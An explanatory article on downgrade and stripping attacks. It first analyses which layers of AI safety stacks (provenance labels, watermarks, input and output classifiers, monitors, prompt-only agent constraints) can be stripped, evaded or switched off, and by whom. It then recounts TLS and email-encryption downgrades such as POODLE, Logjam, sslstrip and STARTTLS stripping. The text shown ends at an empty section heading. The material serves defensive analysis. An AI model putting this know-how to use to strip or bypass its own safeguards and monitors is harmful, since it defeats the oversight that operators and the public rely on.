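# Downgrade and stripping attacks on optional layers of AI safety stacks

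## What a downgrade attack is, and which AI safety layers are optional

A downgrade attack makes a system run with weaker protection than it would otherwise have used. Stripping removes a protection. Both ideas come from network security, where they are about as old as web encryption. They apply to AI because companies add safeguards such as filters and labels to their models, and a model usually keeps working when one is missing.

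The label on an AI-generated picture is an everyday example. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adds provenance metadata to the images its tools generate. This metadata records how the file was made and carries a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes. Its format comes from C2PA, an industry coalition for marking the origin of media. In a PNG file, a common type of image file, C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, places the record in a block of data (a "chunk") with the status "ancillary", meaning that a program can display the picture without it. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, allows a viewer to ignore any ancillary chunk it does not recognise and still show the image. Lilley writes in *PNG Third Edition*, a test page for browser developers, that encountering such a chunk is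 "never an error". A viewer written before the label existed therefore shows the picture normally, with no hint that a label is there. Such a viewer is a legacy component, an older program that ignores a layer because it was not built to recognise it.

PNG chunks can also be marked "critical", which means that a program that doesn't recognize one must tell the user that the image contains information it cannot safely interpret. But W3C discourages new critical chunks, and strict handling of unknown data can cause problems in video. Browsers built on Chromium, the code base of Google Chrome, stop playback as soon as they encounter an unknown top-level block, so C2PA chose a generic container for its video labels. Few publishers would adopt a label that broke their videos. People who add a protection to an existing system tend to put it where old software will ignore it, which makes the protection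 optional.

### Downgrade, stripping, failing open and evasion

The textbook definition, from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), is fairly narrow. In a downgrade attack, a "man in the middle", someone positioned between two parties who can tamper with their messages, interferes while they negotiate which version or protection to use. The parties end up with less protection than the highest level both could have supported. Typically one party offers a list of methods and the other picks from it, so an attacker who controls the list can control which method is chosen. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) points out that some attacks succeed even when only one side supports the weak option. The term is also used outside the web. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on card payments, applies it to tricking the participants in a payment into using a vulnerable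 version of the protocol when they share a safer one.

Stripping is a downgrade that removes a layer entirely, and it doesn't require an attacker. An image editor can strip a C2PA label just by following PNG's rules. C2PA marks its PNG chunk "not safe to copy", which W3C's *Safe to copy bit clarity* describes as a signal that the chunk depends on other data in the file. An editor that changes the picture and does not recognise the chunk must leave it out of the saved copy, which removes the label. The rule is sensible because a signature over the old pixels would not match the new ones.

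When a check is missing or cannot run, a system can fail open, which means continuing without the protection, or fail closed, which means stopping or refusing. Browser engineers call these soft-fail and hard-fail. Many mail servers fail open by sending a message in plain text if they cannot set up encryption for any reason, a choice that Alashwali and Rasmussen described as favouring functionality over security. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots under the control of a large language model, fails closed. It rejects the robot's next action if a signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a field is missing or the policy checker hits an error. This reduces availability, because the robot also stops making progress when the gate, the clock or the network goes down. The designers therefore allow a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help.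 They also warn against a controller that carries out the model's raw command because the gate has crashed, which would make the system fail open despite its fail-closed policy.

Evasion differs from stripping because the layer still runs but gives the wrong result. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, evasion means altering an input to change the system's response. Filters that read text are prone to this, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists obfuscation and indirect phrasing among the ways past them. A better classifier (a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not) reduces evasion but doesn't prevent stripping, since even a perfect classifier blocks nothing if no program calls it. Watermarks, which are signals placed in the content itself for a matching detector to find, are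 a borderline case. If an edit removes the signal, the detector still runs and correctly finds nothing, but this counts as stripping because the file no longer contains the protection.

### The safety stack, in the order a request meets it

A safety stack is the set of safeguards around a deployed model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Each safeguard fails sometimes, so several together should fail less often. Major AI labs have increasingly converged on this approach, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026).

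OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a complete stack of this kind. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses violations. A second safety model then inspects all text and images going into the image generator and can block generation. The same safety model inspects the generated picture before the user sees it. Offline, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of biological misuse, and OpenAI suspends some accounts as a result. The picture carries C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal developed by Google DeepMind.

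OpenAI's test results give some idea of how much the separate layers contribute. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, one of the two new image models produced a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the stack blocked 21.9%, and an unsafe picture reached the user in 1.09% of cases. For sexual content, 10.4% of the results were safe pictures, 89.1% were blocked, and 0.52% were unsafe. Some blocked requests never reached the generator, so the figures don't show what it would have drawn. Still, without the blocking layers, a deployment would have had only the image model's own training to rely on for about nine in ten of the sexual-content prompts.

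The layers differ in who operates them and in who could notice a gap.

| Layer | Who runs it | Who can check it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The developer, or an operator who builds a product on the model | Whoever runs it, from internal logs | The model receives every request and answers as usual |
| The model's safety training | The developer, before release | Anyone who can test the model's answers | A less cautious model answers in the same format |
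| Output classifier | The developer or operator | Whoever runs it, from internal logs | The user receives the answer unscreened |
| Monitoring | The developer or operator, often after the event | Whoever runs it | The service looks the same, and patterns of misuse go unnoticed |
| Watermark | The developer, during or after generation | Anyone with access to the matching detector | The content looks the same, and the detector finds nothing |
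| Provenance metadata | The developer, then any editing tool that supports it | Viewers, platforms and checking sites | The file opens normally, without a label |

Safety training is the only layer in this table that nobody can skip while running the model, because it is part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It is lost only when a different model answers or someone alters the weights. The other layers are separate programs or signals attached to the output, and a system can usually run without them. Monitors that read a model's internal activity fall in between. *AI Security Leaderboard* rates them as harder to bypass, in many cases, than text filters, because they work on the model's own computation. This helps less against stripping than against evasion, because an operator can serve the model without checking the monitor's output.

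### What makes a layer strippable

Three conditions together make a layer strippable:

- The system works without the layer.
- Its absence looks like an innocent legacy case, such as an older file or program that never had it.
- The party that checks for the layer continues when it is missing.

The image label meets all of these conditions. The picture opens without it, and the viewer carries on. A missing label can also be innocent. OpenAI runs a public page where anyone can test an image for OpenAI's signals, and its help text lists possible reasons for an empty result. The picture may still be OpenAI's if someone stripped the metadata, the watermark degraded, the image came from an unsupported source, or it is older than the signals. It may also be an ordinary photograph. The person who uploaded it cannot tell from the result which explanation is correct.

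Removing any one condition protects the layer, but each removal has a drawback. If the label were a critical chunk, people with older image viewers would get warnings about harmless pictures. A stored policy (a record kept by the checking party that a given counterpart always uses a protection) makes a missing protection an error, but somebody has to create the record and keep it accurate. A checker that failed closed would reject every unlabelled image, including all photos from cameras that do not sign files.

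Classifiers meet the condition about innocent absence more strongly than labels do. Someone can inspect a file and see that it has no label, but a user can't tell from an ordinary answer whether the model has a classifier, because the answer is the same either way.

### Who causes the loss

Users and intermediaries can strip a safety layer, as can the textbook network attacker. Users sometimes remove a label just by taking a screenshot. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the user controls the whole stack. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily and that monitoring is harder. An intermediary, such as an image editor or a website that re-saves uploads, can drop a label by accident.

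Operators have the most direct control. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, keeps its moderation rules and verification settings outside the model, in a configuration that the operator controls. The operator can revise these safeguards without retraining, but can also weaken them, and the model will still run.

The model itself can also drop a layer when that layer is only an instruction. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 popular open-source agent systems, programs that let a language model choose and take actions, in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They found 496 places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply, and they graded the constraints around those calls by what it takes to break them. A "prompt-only" constraint is a request to the model that no code verifies, so it fails whenever the model errs or an attacker's text overrides it.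 A "code-checked" constraint fails only through a bug in the check. A "capability-bound" constraint cannot fail, because the program never gave the model the ability to violate it.

Programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code, but 67% of the constraints on the request itself were only instructions to the model. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every constraint the researchers expected of them. The 5.3% figure depends on a judgement about what each call needed. AI agents made that judgement without seeing the code, and human reviewers then checked it. The runtime tests are firmer evidence. Weng and colleagues tried 60 mechanisms behind the more dangerous gaps, and 38 of them triggered. A small code fix that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38.

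### A taxonomy from web encryption

Alashwali and Rasmussen provide terms for comparing cases like these. They analysed fifteen published downgrade attacks involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and, optionally, email, and described each attack along four dimensions, which they call vectors.

The element is the algorithm, protocol version or entire encryption layer that the attacker targets. The vulnerability is the flaw that lets the attack work. It can be in the implementation, in the design (so that even a perfect implementation has it) or in the trust model, as when two servers share a key and the weaker one endangers the stronger. The method is whether the attacker modifies, drops or injects messages. The damage is "broken" security if the attacker can defeat a main guarantee such as secrecy, or "weakened" security if the parties end up using a less preferred mode that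 nobody has yet broken.

Thirteen of the fifteen attacks count as broken security, but this is weak evidence of how severe downgrades usually are. Nine of the fifteen had no working implementation, and the researchers mostly assumed the worst case for those nine.

The old image viewer fits this scheme in part. The element is a whole layer, the signed label. The vulnerability is in the design, since the viewer follows the PNG rules. Alashwali and Rasmussen classify mail servers that fail open the same way, because the mail standard never required encryption. The damage depends on what else the file carries. The guarantee that a reader can trace the picture is broken if the label was the only sign of origin, and weakened if a watermark survives. No method in the scheme fits well, because nobody modified, dropped or injected anything. "Dropping" applies only when an editor discards the label.

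The gap comes from the attacker model. Alashwali and Rasmussen assume an outsider who can read, change, drop and inject messages between two parties who both want the stronger protection. They left protocols other than TLS to future work, and AI systems fit this assumption poorly. The person who gains from a missing classifier is often the user, who is one of the two parties, and the other party may be the operator who switched it off. Often the parties don't negotiate protection at all. For example, a viewer never asks for a label, so there is no agreed level of protection to fall below.

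Two honest parties can protect themselves from an outsider by comparing authenticated records of what each of them sent, but the comparison is useless if the party responsible for making it is the one that left the layer out. In an AI case, we therefore also need to know who dropped the layer and whether that party wanted it there in the first place, which the four vectors do not cover.

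## Web encryption: weaker modes and removed encryption

Web encryption is the textbook setting for a downgrade attack, since the browser and the website are usually both configured for strong protection. Researchers and engineers have been attacking and repairing how the two negotiate encryption since the 1990s, and nearly every repair had to work alongside software that did not support it.

HTTPS is ordinary web traffic (HTTP) carried inside TLS, the protocol that replaced SSL. From oldest to newest, the versions are SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0, TLS 1.1, TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3.

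### How a browser and a server agree on protection

A connection begins with a handshake, a short exchange of messages before the server sends any page. The browser (the "client") sends a hello message with the protocol versions it supports, a random number and a list of ciphersuites. A ciphersuite is a named combination of algorithms for agreeing on a key, encrypting data and detecting changes. The server replies with the ciphersuite it has chosen, its own random number and a certificate, which ties its public key to the site's name.

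The two sides then need a shared secret key, and many connections use Diffie-Hellman to create one. Each side picks a secret number, computes a public value from it and sends that value to the other. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both get the same result. An eavesdropper sees only the public values, and working backwards from them takes an impractical amount of computing if the numbers are large enough. The server chooses the "group", the parameters that determine how large the numbers are.

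The hello messages are unprotected because the two sides don't share a key yet. In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, Rescorla (2026) warns designers that attackers can insert, remove or replace parts of these messages until the handshake has been authenticated. The two sides therefore have to check later that nobody tampered with them. Most of the attacks below work because that check was missing, incomplete or relied on a weak key.

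Offering several modes is more complex than offering one, but it lets operators retire a broken algorithm without replacing the whole protocol. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska et al., 2016) points out that operators responded to several TLS vulnerabilities just by changing their settings. The same flexibility keeps old options available. TLS software commonly supported hundreds of ciphersuites, including some that researchers had already broken.

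### SSL 2.0 and the check that SSL 3.0 added

SSL 2.0 had no check on the negotiation. Wagner and Schneier (1997) explained in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* that an attacker could edit the list of ciphersuites on its way to the server and leave only weak ones. The weak ones existed largely because US law restricted exports of strong cryptography in the 1990s, so products included "export-grade" modes with short keys. After such an edit, two parties that both preferred strong encryption would use the export version without knowing it, so a connection was only as secure as the weakest option both sides allowed.

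SSL 3.0 fixed this with a "Finished" message at the end of the handshake. Each side computes a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that requires a secret key, over the handshake messages it sent and received. If someone edited the list, the two sides have different records, so the codes don't match and the connection ends. The negotiation is still unencrypted, but neither side is supposed to accept page data until it has verified the other's code.

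The Finished code in SSL 3.0 did not cover the short message that tells the other side to switch on the protection they have just agreed on. Wagner and Schneier showed that an attacker could strip that protection by removing the message, because both sides could then carry on without ever enabling it. The attack applied only to ciphersuites that authenticate data without encrypting it, or that encrypt it very weakly. Wagner and Schneier did not try it in practice, but they found that a test version of Netscape's reference code lacked the necessary safeguard, which a developer then added.

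Wagner and Schneier drew a general rule from flaws like these, which they called the Horton principle: "authenticate what was meant, not what was said." A party should authenticate both the data it receives and everything it uses to interpret that data. SSL 3.0 also broke this rule by having a server sign its key parameters but not the name of the method they belonged to. That omission remained in TLS 1.2 and made Logjam possible eighteen years later.

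A bigger problem was that many servers still accepted SSL 2.0 to support old browsers. An attacker could rewrite an SSL 3.0 hello to look like an SSL 2.0 one. The rest of the handshake would then run under SSL 2.0, which had no Finished check, so the check in SSL 3.0 could not protect the connection.

Paul Kocher, a cryptographer, found a way for browsers to signal support for SSL 3.0 within an SSL 2.0 connection. In SSL 2.0, the browser encrypts a secret to the server's public key and fills the unused space with random bytes. Browsers that supported SSL 3.0 put a fixed pattern there instead. A server that also supported SSL 3.0 refused any SSL 2.0 connection with this pattern, since it meant that both sides supported the newer version. Attackers could not remove the pattern because it was encrypted. Old browsers still sent random bytes, so they could connect as before.

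This trick was easy to deploy because it needed support from new software on both sides but no changes to old software. It was also fragile because it depended on SSL 2.0 having only one way of exchanging keys. A related countermeasure in later versions introduced a new weakness. Clients put their newest supported version inside the encrypted secret, and Bhargavan and colleagues cite work by Klíma and others showing that many servers' responses revealed whether this version matched the one in the hello message. Attackers could use those responses to help decrypt the secret.

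Wagner and Schneier expected the problem to disappear once servers stopped accepting SSL 2.0. Nearly twenty years later, according to Bhargavan and colleagues, about 10% of web servers still supported it.

### POODLE: browsers that retried with older versions

By 2014 TLS had a working way to negotiate versions. A browser could offer TLS 1.2, and an older server could answer with TLS 1.0. But some servers had bugs that made them fail when offered a version they didn't recognise. Browser developers worked around this by having the browser retry failed handshakes with older versions, down to SSL 3.0. Engineers called this the "downgrade dance".

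Google's blog post *This POODLE bites* (2014) announced the POODLE attack and reported that nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0, which was almost 18 years old. The technical advisory, *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), explained that buggy servers, network glitches and attackers could all make a browser retry a connection with an older protocol version. The browser could not tell a buggy server from an attacker who was blocking its messages. If the attacker blocked every attempt to use TLS, the browser would eventually offer SSL 3.0.

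TLS therefore met the conditions for a strippable layer, since a failed handshake looked like an innocent legacy case and the browser continued anyway.

The Finished check did not detect the downgrade, because each retry was a new handshake. In the last one, the browser offered SSL 3.0 as its best version and the server received that offer, so their records matched. Neither record included the earlier failed attempts, which would have shown that something was wrong.

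Once the connection was using SSL 3.0, the attacker could exploit flaws in its encryption. One family of ciphers did not authenticate the padding, the filler added to complete a block of data. An attacker who could also make the victim's browser send requests could recover a login cookie (the token that keeps a user signed in) with an average of 256 requests per byte. The main alternative cipher leaked secrets that were sent repeatedly. Möller and colleagues concluded that SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suites left, so the only complete fix was to stop using it.

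### Logjam: a weak key that defeats the check

Logjam, published in 2015, used another leftover of the export rules, a set of ciphersuites that limited Diffie-Hellman to 512-bit numbers. It did not need a retry or an old protocol version. The rules had lapsed, but *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a March 2015 scan, 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains still accepted the export suites.

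Modern browsers never offered these suites, which should have protected their users. But the server's signature covered only the two random numbers and the Diffie-Hellman values, not the name of the ciphersuite, and the signed message had the same format for strong and weak suites. An attacker in the middle could therefore make the server choose an export suite while showing the browser a normal one. The browser then received 512-bit parameters with the server's genuine signature. Many browsers accepted parameters of any size, so the handshake continued.

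At this point the two sides had different records of the handshake, and the Finished check should have exposed the attack. It failed because of where its key came from. In simplified form:

*k* = kdf(*g*<sup>*xy*</sup> mod *p*)

check = mac(*k*, record of the handshake)

Here *x* and *y* are the two secret numbers, *g* and *p* are the public parameters of the group, and kdf turns the shared result into a key. If *p* is only 512 bits long, an attacker can work out one of the secret numbers, compute *k*, and then forge the codes that each side expects to see. Bhargavan wrote in *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* that the protection against downgrades "itself depends on downgradeable parameters".

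The attacker has to finish the calculation while the connection is still open. Adrian and colleagues showed that this was feasible. Most of the work depends only on *p*, so it can be done in advance, and 92% of the popular sites that accepted export suites used one of two values of *p*. Preparing for each value took a week of computing, after which breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds. That is long for a web page, but the researchers found ways around the browsers' time limits.

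Some browsers also sent their first request before receiving the server's Finished message, to save time. An attacker could record this request and decrypt it later, even if the handshake then failed, because the browser had sent the data before the handshake check was complete.

Major browsers responded by rejecting short Diffie-Hellman parameters, and Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman. FREAK, an attack published two months before Logjam, also used export-grade keys, but it needed a bug in the browser. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol, so even a browser that followed the standard was vulnerable.

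### A definition of downgrade security

These attacks revealed a gap in existing security proofs, most of which examined one mode at a time or assumed that both parties allowed only strong modes. Bhargavan and colleagues set out to define what it means for a protocol to resist downgrades when some of its modes are weak.

Each party starts with a configuration, *cfg*, which lists the versions, algorithms and keys it accepts. The handshake produces a *mode*, the combination the parties actually use. The definition adds two things:

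- **Nego** is a function that takes the two configurations and returns the mode the parties would negotiate if no attacker interfered.
- **DP**, the downgrade-protection predicate, is true for the pairs of configurations for which the protocol is supposed to give protection.

A session is one party's run of the protocol. Two sessions are partners if they have opposite roles and share a unique identifier, such as the pair of random numbers from the hello messages. A session π has been downgraded if it completes, it has a partner π′ for which DP(π.*cfg*, π′.*cfg*) is true, and

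π.*mode* ≠ Nego(π.*cfg*, π′.*cfg*).

The protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting protected parties to complete a handshake in a mode other than the one Nego returns. An attacker can still block the connection.

The definition counts any departure from Nego's answer as a downgrade, even if nobody has broken the resulting mode. If several modes are equally good, Nego can return a set, and any mode in it is acceptable. DP shows a protocol's limits. In SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, a well-configured client that insists on strong signatures is protected whatever the other side supports. A TLS 1.2 client is not protected if the server allows weak Diffie-Hellman groups.

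Bhargavan and colleagues proved that if a protocol has downgrade security, weak modes that the parties would never choose by themselves don't make their connection less secure. An operator could then keep an old mode for old clients without exposing newer ones, whereas without downgrade security, keeping the old mode puts all clients at risk.

#### The strong and the weak group

Their worked example is a simple protocol in which two parties, A and B, agree on a Diffie-Hellman group. Both accept a strong group and a weak one, and both prefer the strong one. The protocol goes like this:

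1. A sends B the list [strong, weak].
2. B chooses a group and sends the choice with its public value.
3. A sends its own public value and signs the chosen group and both public values.
4. B signs the same three items.

With no attacker, B chooses the strong group, so Nego returns "strong". If an attacker shortens A's list to [weak], B can only choose the weak group. A accepts this choice because the weak group was on its original list. Both parties sign "weak", and both signatures are valid. The session completes with the weak group even though Nego returns the strong one, so the protocol is not downgrade secure for these configurations.

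The first message, A's list, is the unsigned one. The signatures prove that A and B agree on the outcome, but not that B saw everything A offered. In Logjam, by contrast, the two sides disagreed about the ciphersuite and the attacker forged the evidence. Here the attacker can complete the downgrade without forging anything, and has to break the weak group only to read the traffic.

To fix this, A signs its list, and B signs the list it received together with its choice. A can then see if B received a shorter list. Without the fix, protection is guaranteed only for pairs with at most one group in common, because an attacker can't downgrade them to another group.

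Real protocols have made several versions of this mistake. Bhargavan compares what their signatures cover, including those of IKE, a protocol for setting up virtual private networks:

| Protocol | What the signatures cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 (server's signature) | The random numbers and key parameters | The offered list and the chosen ciphersuite |
| IKEv1 | The groups on offer | Which group the parties chose |
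| IKEv2 | Each party's own messages | Whether the other party received the same offer |
| SSH-2 and TLS 1.3 | The whole exchange | Neither the offer nor the choice |

Signing the whole exchange protects it only if the signature method is secure. TLS 1.2 allowed signatures based on MD5, an old hash function for which researchers can find two inputs with the same output. Bhargavan reports an attack that used this weakness to defeat TLS 1.2 client signatures, which took about an hour per connection on a 48-core machine. If both parties accept a mode that is insecure in every respect, no cryptographic check can keep an attacker from moving them to it.

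### The repairs, and what each needs from older software

The first repair for POODLE was a signal that a connection attempt was a retry. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015, RFC 7507) has the browser add a special entry to its ciphersuite list whenever it falls back to an older version. The entry does not stand for a real cipher, and an old server ignores it like any other unknown entry. An updated server ends the connection with an error if it supports a newer version than the one the browser offered.

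The signal is part of the hello message, so the Finished check detects any attempt to delete it. The repair therefore works only if every version in use has a sound check of this kind. The attack still works if both sides allow SSL 3.0 and one of them doesn't support the signal, as Möller and colleagues acknowledged.

Failing closed caused some trouble for honest users. A network glitch could make a client retry with an older protocol version, which an updated server would then reject. Moeller and Langley told these clients to try again with their best version. Sites that ran old and new servers side by side had a harder problem, because an old, buggy server could make a browser fall back and a new server could then reject the fallback. Moeller and Langley advised these sites to update all the software before enabling the new protocol version. They also let browser makers leave the signal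 out while a new version was being introduced, if a slightly older version was safe enough and the connection would otherwise fail.

TLS 1.3 addressed the problem more fully by having the server sign the whole exchange, which stops an attacker from choosing a weak ciphersuite as in Logjam. But servers would have to support TLS 1.2 for years, and Bhargavan and colleagues found that an attacker could downgrade a connection from an early draft of TLS 1.3 to TLS 1.2 and then use the old attacks.

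Their answer was to put a marker in the server's random number. TLS 1.2 signatures do not cover the version, but in Diffie-Hellman handshakes they do cover the random numbers. In the final standard, a TLS 1.3 server that ends up using an older version writes a fixed pattern into part of its random number. A TLS 1.3 browser that finds the pattern ends the connection, because the pattern shows that both sides support a newer version, while old browsers treat it as part of an ordinary random number. This is the same idea as Kocher's padding, except that a signature, rather than encryption, protects the marker.

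Older software again needs no changes. A server that doesn't support TLS 1.3 sends no marker, but its users lose nothing, since they couldn't have used TLS 1.3 with it anyway. An attacker can't make a new server look like an old one, because removing the marker would invalidate the signature. Bhargavan and colleagues proved that, with this repair and a related one for retries, a client that supports older versions is as well protected as one that supports only TLS 1.3. The proof covers only Diffie-Hellman handshakes. If the parties fall back to an older method in which the browser encrypts a secret with the server's RSA key, the server doesn't sign its random number, so the marker is no longer protected.

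TLS 1.3 also removed much of the reason for the downgrade dance. The browser now lists the versions it supports in an extension, an optional field that old servers ignore, so fewer servers fail when a browser offers a new version. Image labels are easy to lose because old software ignores their fields too, but in TLS the browser and server authenticate the exchange afterwards, so they can detect the loss.

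The last repair is to switch old modes off. This is the only repair that greatly affects older software, because anything that supports nothing newer can no longer connect. Only one side has to make the change. If either the browser or the server refuses SSL 3.0, POODLE is impossible. But removal tends to be slow. Bhargavan and colleagues cited scans in which about a quarter of web servers still supported export-grade suites, about fifteen years after those suites were deprecated. The current standard forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1, though not TLS 1.2. RFC 8996, which deprecated those two versions, also made Moeller and Langley's fallback signal obsolete.

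Even an up-to-date browser can't guarantee a strong connection if another program makes the connection for it. Some antivirus products and company networks intercept HTTPS, decrypt it and open their own connection to the site. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10–40% of such connections advertised cryptographic options with known breaks. The intercepting tools, often installed for security, caused these downgrades without an attacker.

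### SSL stripping: removing HTTPS altogether

All these repairs depend on a handshake. If the browser never requests HTTPS, there is no list to sign and no Finished message to check. In *Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange*, Kohlweiss, Bhargavan and colleagues open their presentation with this everyday form of downgrade, an address that changes from "https://" to "http://".

Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher, demonstrated the attack at the Black Hat conference in 2009 with a tool called sslstrip. At the time, people usually reached secure pages by following a link or typing an address without "https://". The browser made an unencrypted request, and the site redirected it to HTTPS. An attacker who controlled the network, for example at a public Wi-Fi hotspot, could use sslstrip to intercept that first request, connect to the site over HTTPS, and pass the pages to the user over plain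 HTTP with the secure links changed to insecure ones.

From the site's side, this looked like a normal encrypted connection. The browser displayed an ordinary HTTP page and showed no certificate warning because it had not received a certificate. The user's only clue was a missing padlock or a missing "s" in the address, which did not look suspicious because many websites at the time used plain HTTP.

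The definition of downgrade security does not help here, because the browser has no TLS session to compare with Nego's output. Before it connects, the browser needs a record that this site always uses HTTPS.

### HSTS: a stored policy for each site

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which Hodges, Jackson and Barth specified in RFC 6797 in 2012, lets a site's operator tell browsers to connect only over HTTPS. The site sends this policy in a header over HTTPS, and the browser stores it for a stated period, often a year or more. During that period, the browser changes any "http://" address for the site to "https://" before sending anything. If it can't make a secure connection, it shows an error and doesn't let the user click through a certificate warning as it otherwise might.

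The HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) header removes the ambiguity that SSL stripping depends on, and the browser refuses to connect if it can't do so securely. Old browsers ignore the header and work as before, without the protection. Browsers that support the header ignore it if it arrives over plain HTTP, because an attacker could have added it to make a site without HTTPS unreachable.

The site has to keep HTTPS working for as long as any browser stores the policy, because an expired certificate now locks visitors out instead of producing a warning they can dismiss. If the site extends the policy to all its subdomains, a forgotten internal service without HTTPS becomes unreachable too. To withdraw the policy, the site has to send a new header over a working HTTPS connection, so an operator cannot fix a broken setup by going back to HTTP.

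HSTS also has a gap on the first visit. A browser that has never reached the site securely has no policy for it, so an attacker present at that moment can strip both HTTPS and the HSTS header. The gap returns on a new device, after the policy expires, or after the user clears the browser's data. This is a much narrower problem than the original one because the attacker has to be there at the right time, but a traveller with a new laptop on hotel Wi-Fi could still be exposed.

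Browser makers close the gap for some sites with preload lists built into the browser. Google's Chrome project maintains the main list, and other major browsers use lists based on it. To join, site owners must apply and commit to a policy that lasts at least a year and covers all subdomains. Some entire domain endings, including .dev and .app, are on the list. Joining is hard to reverse because a removal only reaches users when they update their browsers. A list of individual sites also leaves out most of the web.

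### Browser defaults

Browsers have begun trying HTTPS first even for sites that have set no HTTPS policy. Chrome started doing this in 2021 for addresses typed without a prefix, and later extended it to "http://" links. Firefox made a similar change the default in version 136, in March 2025. Both browsers fell back to HTTP if the HTTPS attempt failed.

Trying HTTPS first and falling back to HTTP keeps old sites working and protects against people who only listen to the network. It does little against an active attacker, who can block the HTTPS attempt and wait for the HTTP one. POODLE exploited the same weakness in the downgrade dance, but here the user ends up with no encryption at all.

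Asking the user whether to proceed is a middle course between failing open and failing closed. Chrome has long had an optional setting to warn users before opening a site without HTTPS. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome 154, scheduled for October 2026, would turn this setting on by default for the first visit to any public site without HTTPS. The planned default excludes private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which valid certificates are much harder to get.

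## Email encryption and certificate checks: continuing when protection is missing

Chrome can ask a user before opening a site without HTTPS, but a mail server relaying a message usually can't ask the sender, who is no longer waiting. The server needs a rule for when encryption is unavailable, and for most of email's history that rule has been to send the message anyway. For many years, browsers similarly loaded a site even when they could not check whether its certificate had been revoked.

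### How mail servers agree to encrypt

Email travels between servers over SMTP, a protocol from 1981 that originally had no encryption. RFC 3207, from 2002, defines an extension called STARTTLS that lets two servers switch to TLS partway through an unencrypted connection. The sending server connects in plain text and greets the receiving server, which replies with a list of the features it supports. If the list includes STARTTLS, the sender asks to use it, the servers run a TLS handshake, and the message travels encrypted. Otherwise, the sender transmits the message in plain text.

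The receiving server's list of supported extensions is unencrypted, so anyone who controls a network between the two servers can remove the STARTTLS entry. As with SSL stripping, no TLS handshake follows, so no Finished check exposes the change. The sender can't tell an edited list from one sent by an old server without STARTTLS, and it sends the mail unencrypted in both cases.

Most senders also accept a receiving server's certificate even when they don't trust it. APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, lists this as one of three options, along with falling back to plain text and refusing to send. The mail still arrives, and the encryption protects it from eavesdroppers, but not from an attacker who impersonates the receiving server.

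### How much mail lost its encryption

*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) measured how often mail went unprotected, using Gmail's connection logs from January 2014 to April 2015 and tests of the mail servers of 792,494 popular domains. By the end of that period, 80% of Gmail's outgoing messages and 60% of its incoming messages were encrypted. Both figures had risen quickly, largely because Yahoo and Outlook had turned encryption on.

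The share of mail that was encrypted could also fall without causing any errors. In October 2014, the encrypted share of mail sent from Gmail dropped from 73% to 50%, reaching its low on the day POODLE became public. Durumeric and colleagues suspected that administrators had broken their servers' encryption while trying to disable SSL 3.0. Because Gmail failed open, it sent mail to those servers in plain text.

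To look for tampering, the researchers scanned the public internet from the University of Michigan and asked every mail server they could reach to start encryption. Some mail servers repeat back a command they don't understand, so a garbled repeat meant that something had altered the request in transit. Only about 14% of the 4.2 million servers that failed to start TLS repeated the command, and 5,756 of those repeated an altered version. The researchers then found the same kind of alteration in the feature lists of another 35,649 servers, bringing the total to 41,405 servers in more than 190 countries.

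The researchers compared the addresses of these servers with a week of Gmail's incoming mail. In Tunisia, 96.13% of the mail to Gmail came from affected addresses. In six other countries, the share ranged from 20.3% in Lesotho to 25.6% in Iraq, with Kenya, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Uganda in between. Worldwide, the share was small.

The country figures are based on where messages came from, since the researchers did not observe each message losing its encryption. The server count is probably too low because most servers don't repeat unknown commands, the scan could not reach some local servers, and it would have missed any equipment that deleted the STARTTLS entry cleanly.

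Much of the equipment responsible was probably installed for security. Cisco advertised firewalls that blanked out STARTTLS so that they could inspect passing mail and drop suspicious messages. Nearly all the tampering matched this pattern, although other products may also blank out the command. In 423 networks, every mail server was affected. Companies ran 43% of these networks, and the rest included internet providers, banks, universities, hospitals and airports.

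Cisco's documentation omitted the drawbacks, so administrators may not have known that their mail was crossing the public internet in plain text. Durumeric and colleagues recommended devices that accept an encrypted connection, inspect the mail and encrypt it again for the next server. EFF, a digital rights group, reported that some internet providers stripped STARTTLS too. The stripping mostly went unnoticed because it tended to affect home connections, where few people run mail servers.

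### Why mail operators chose to fail open

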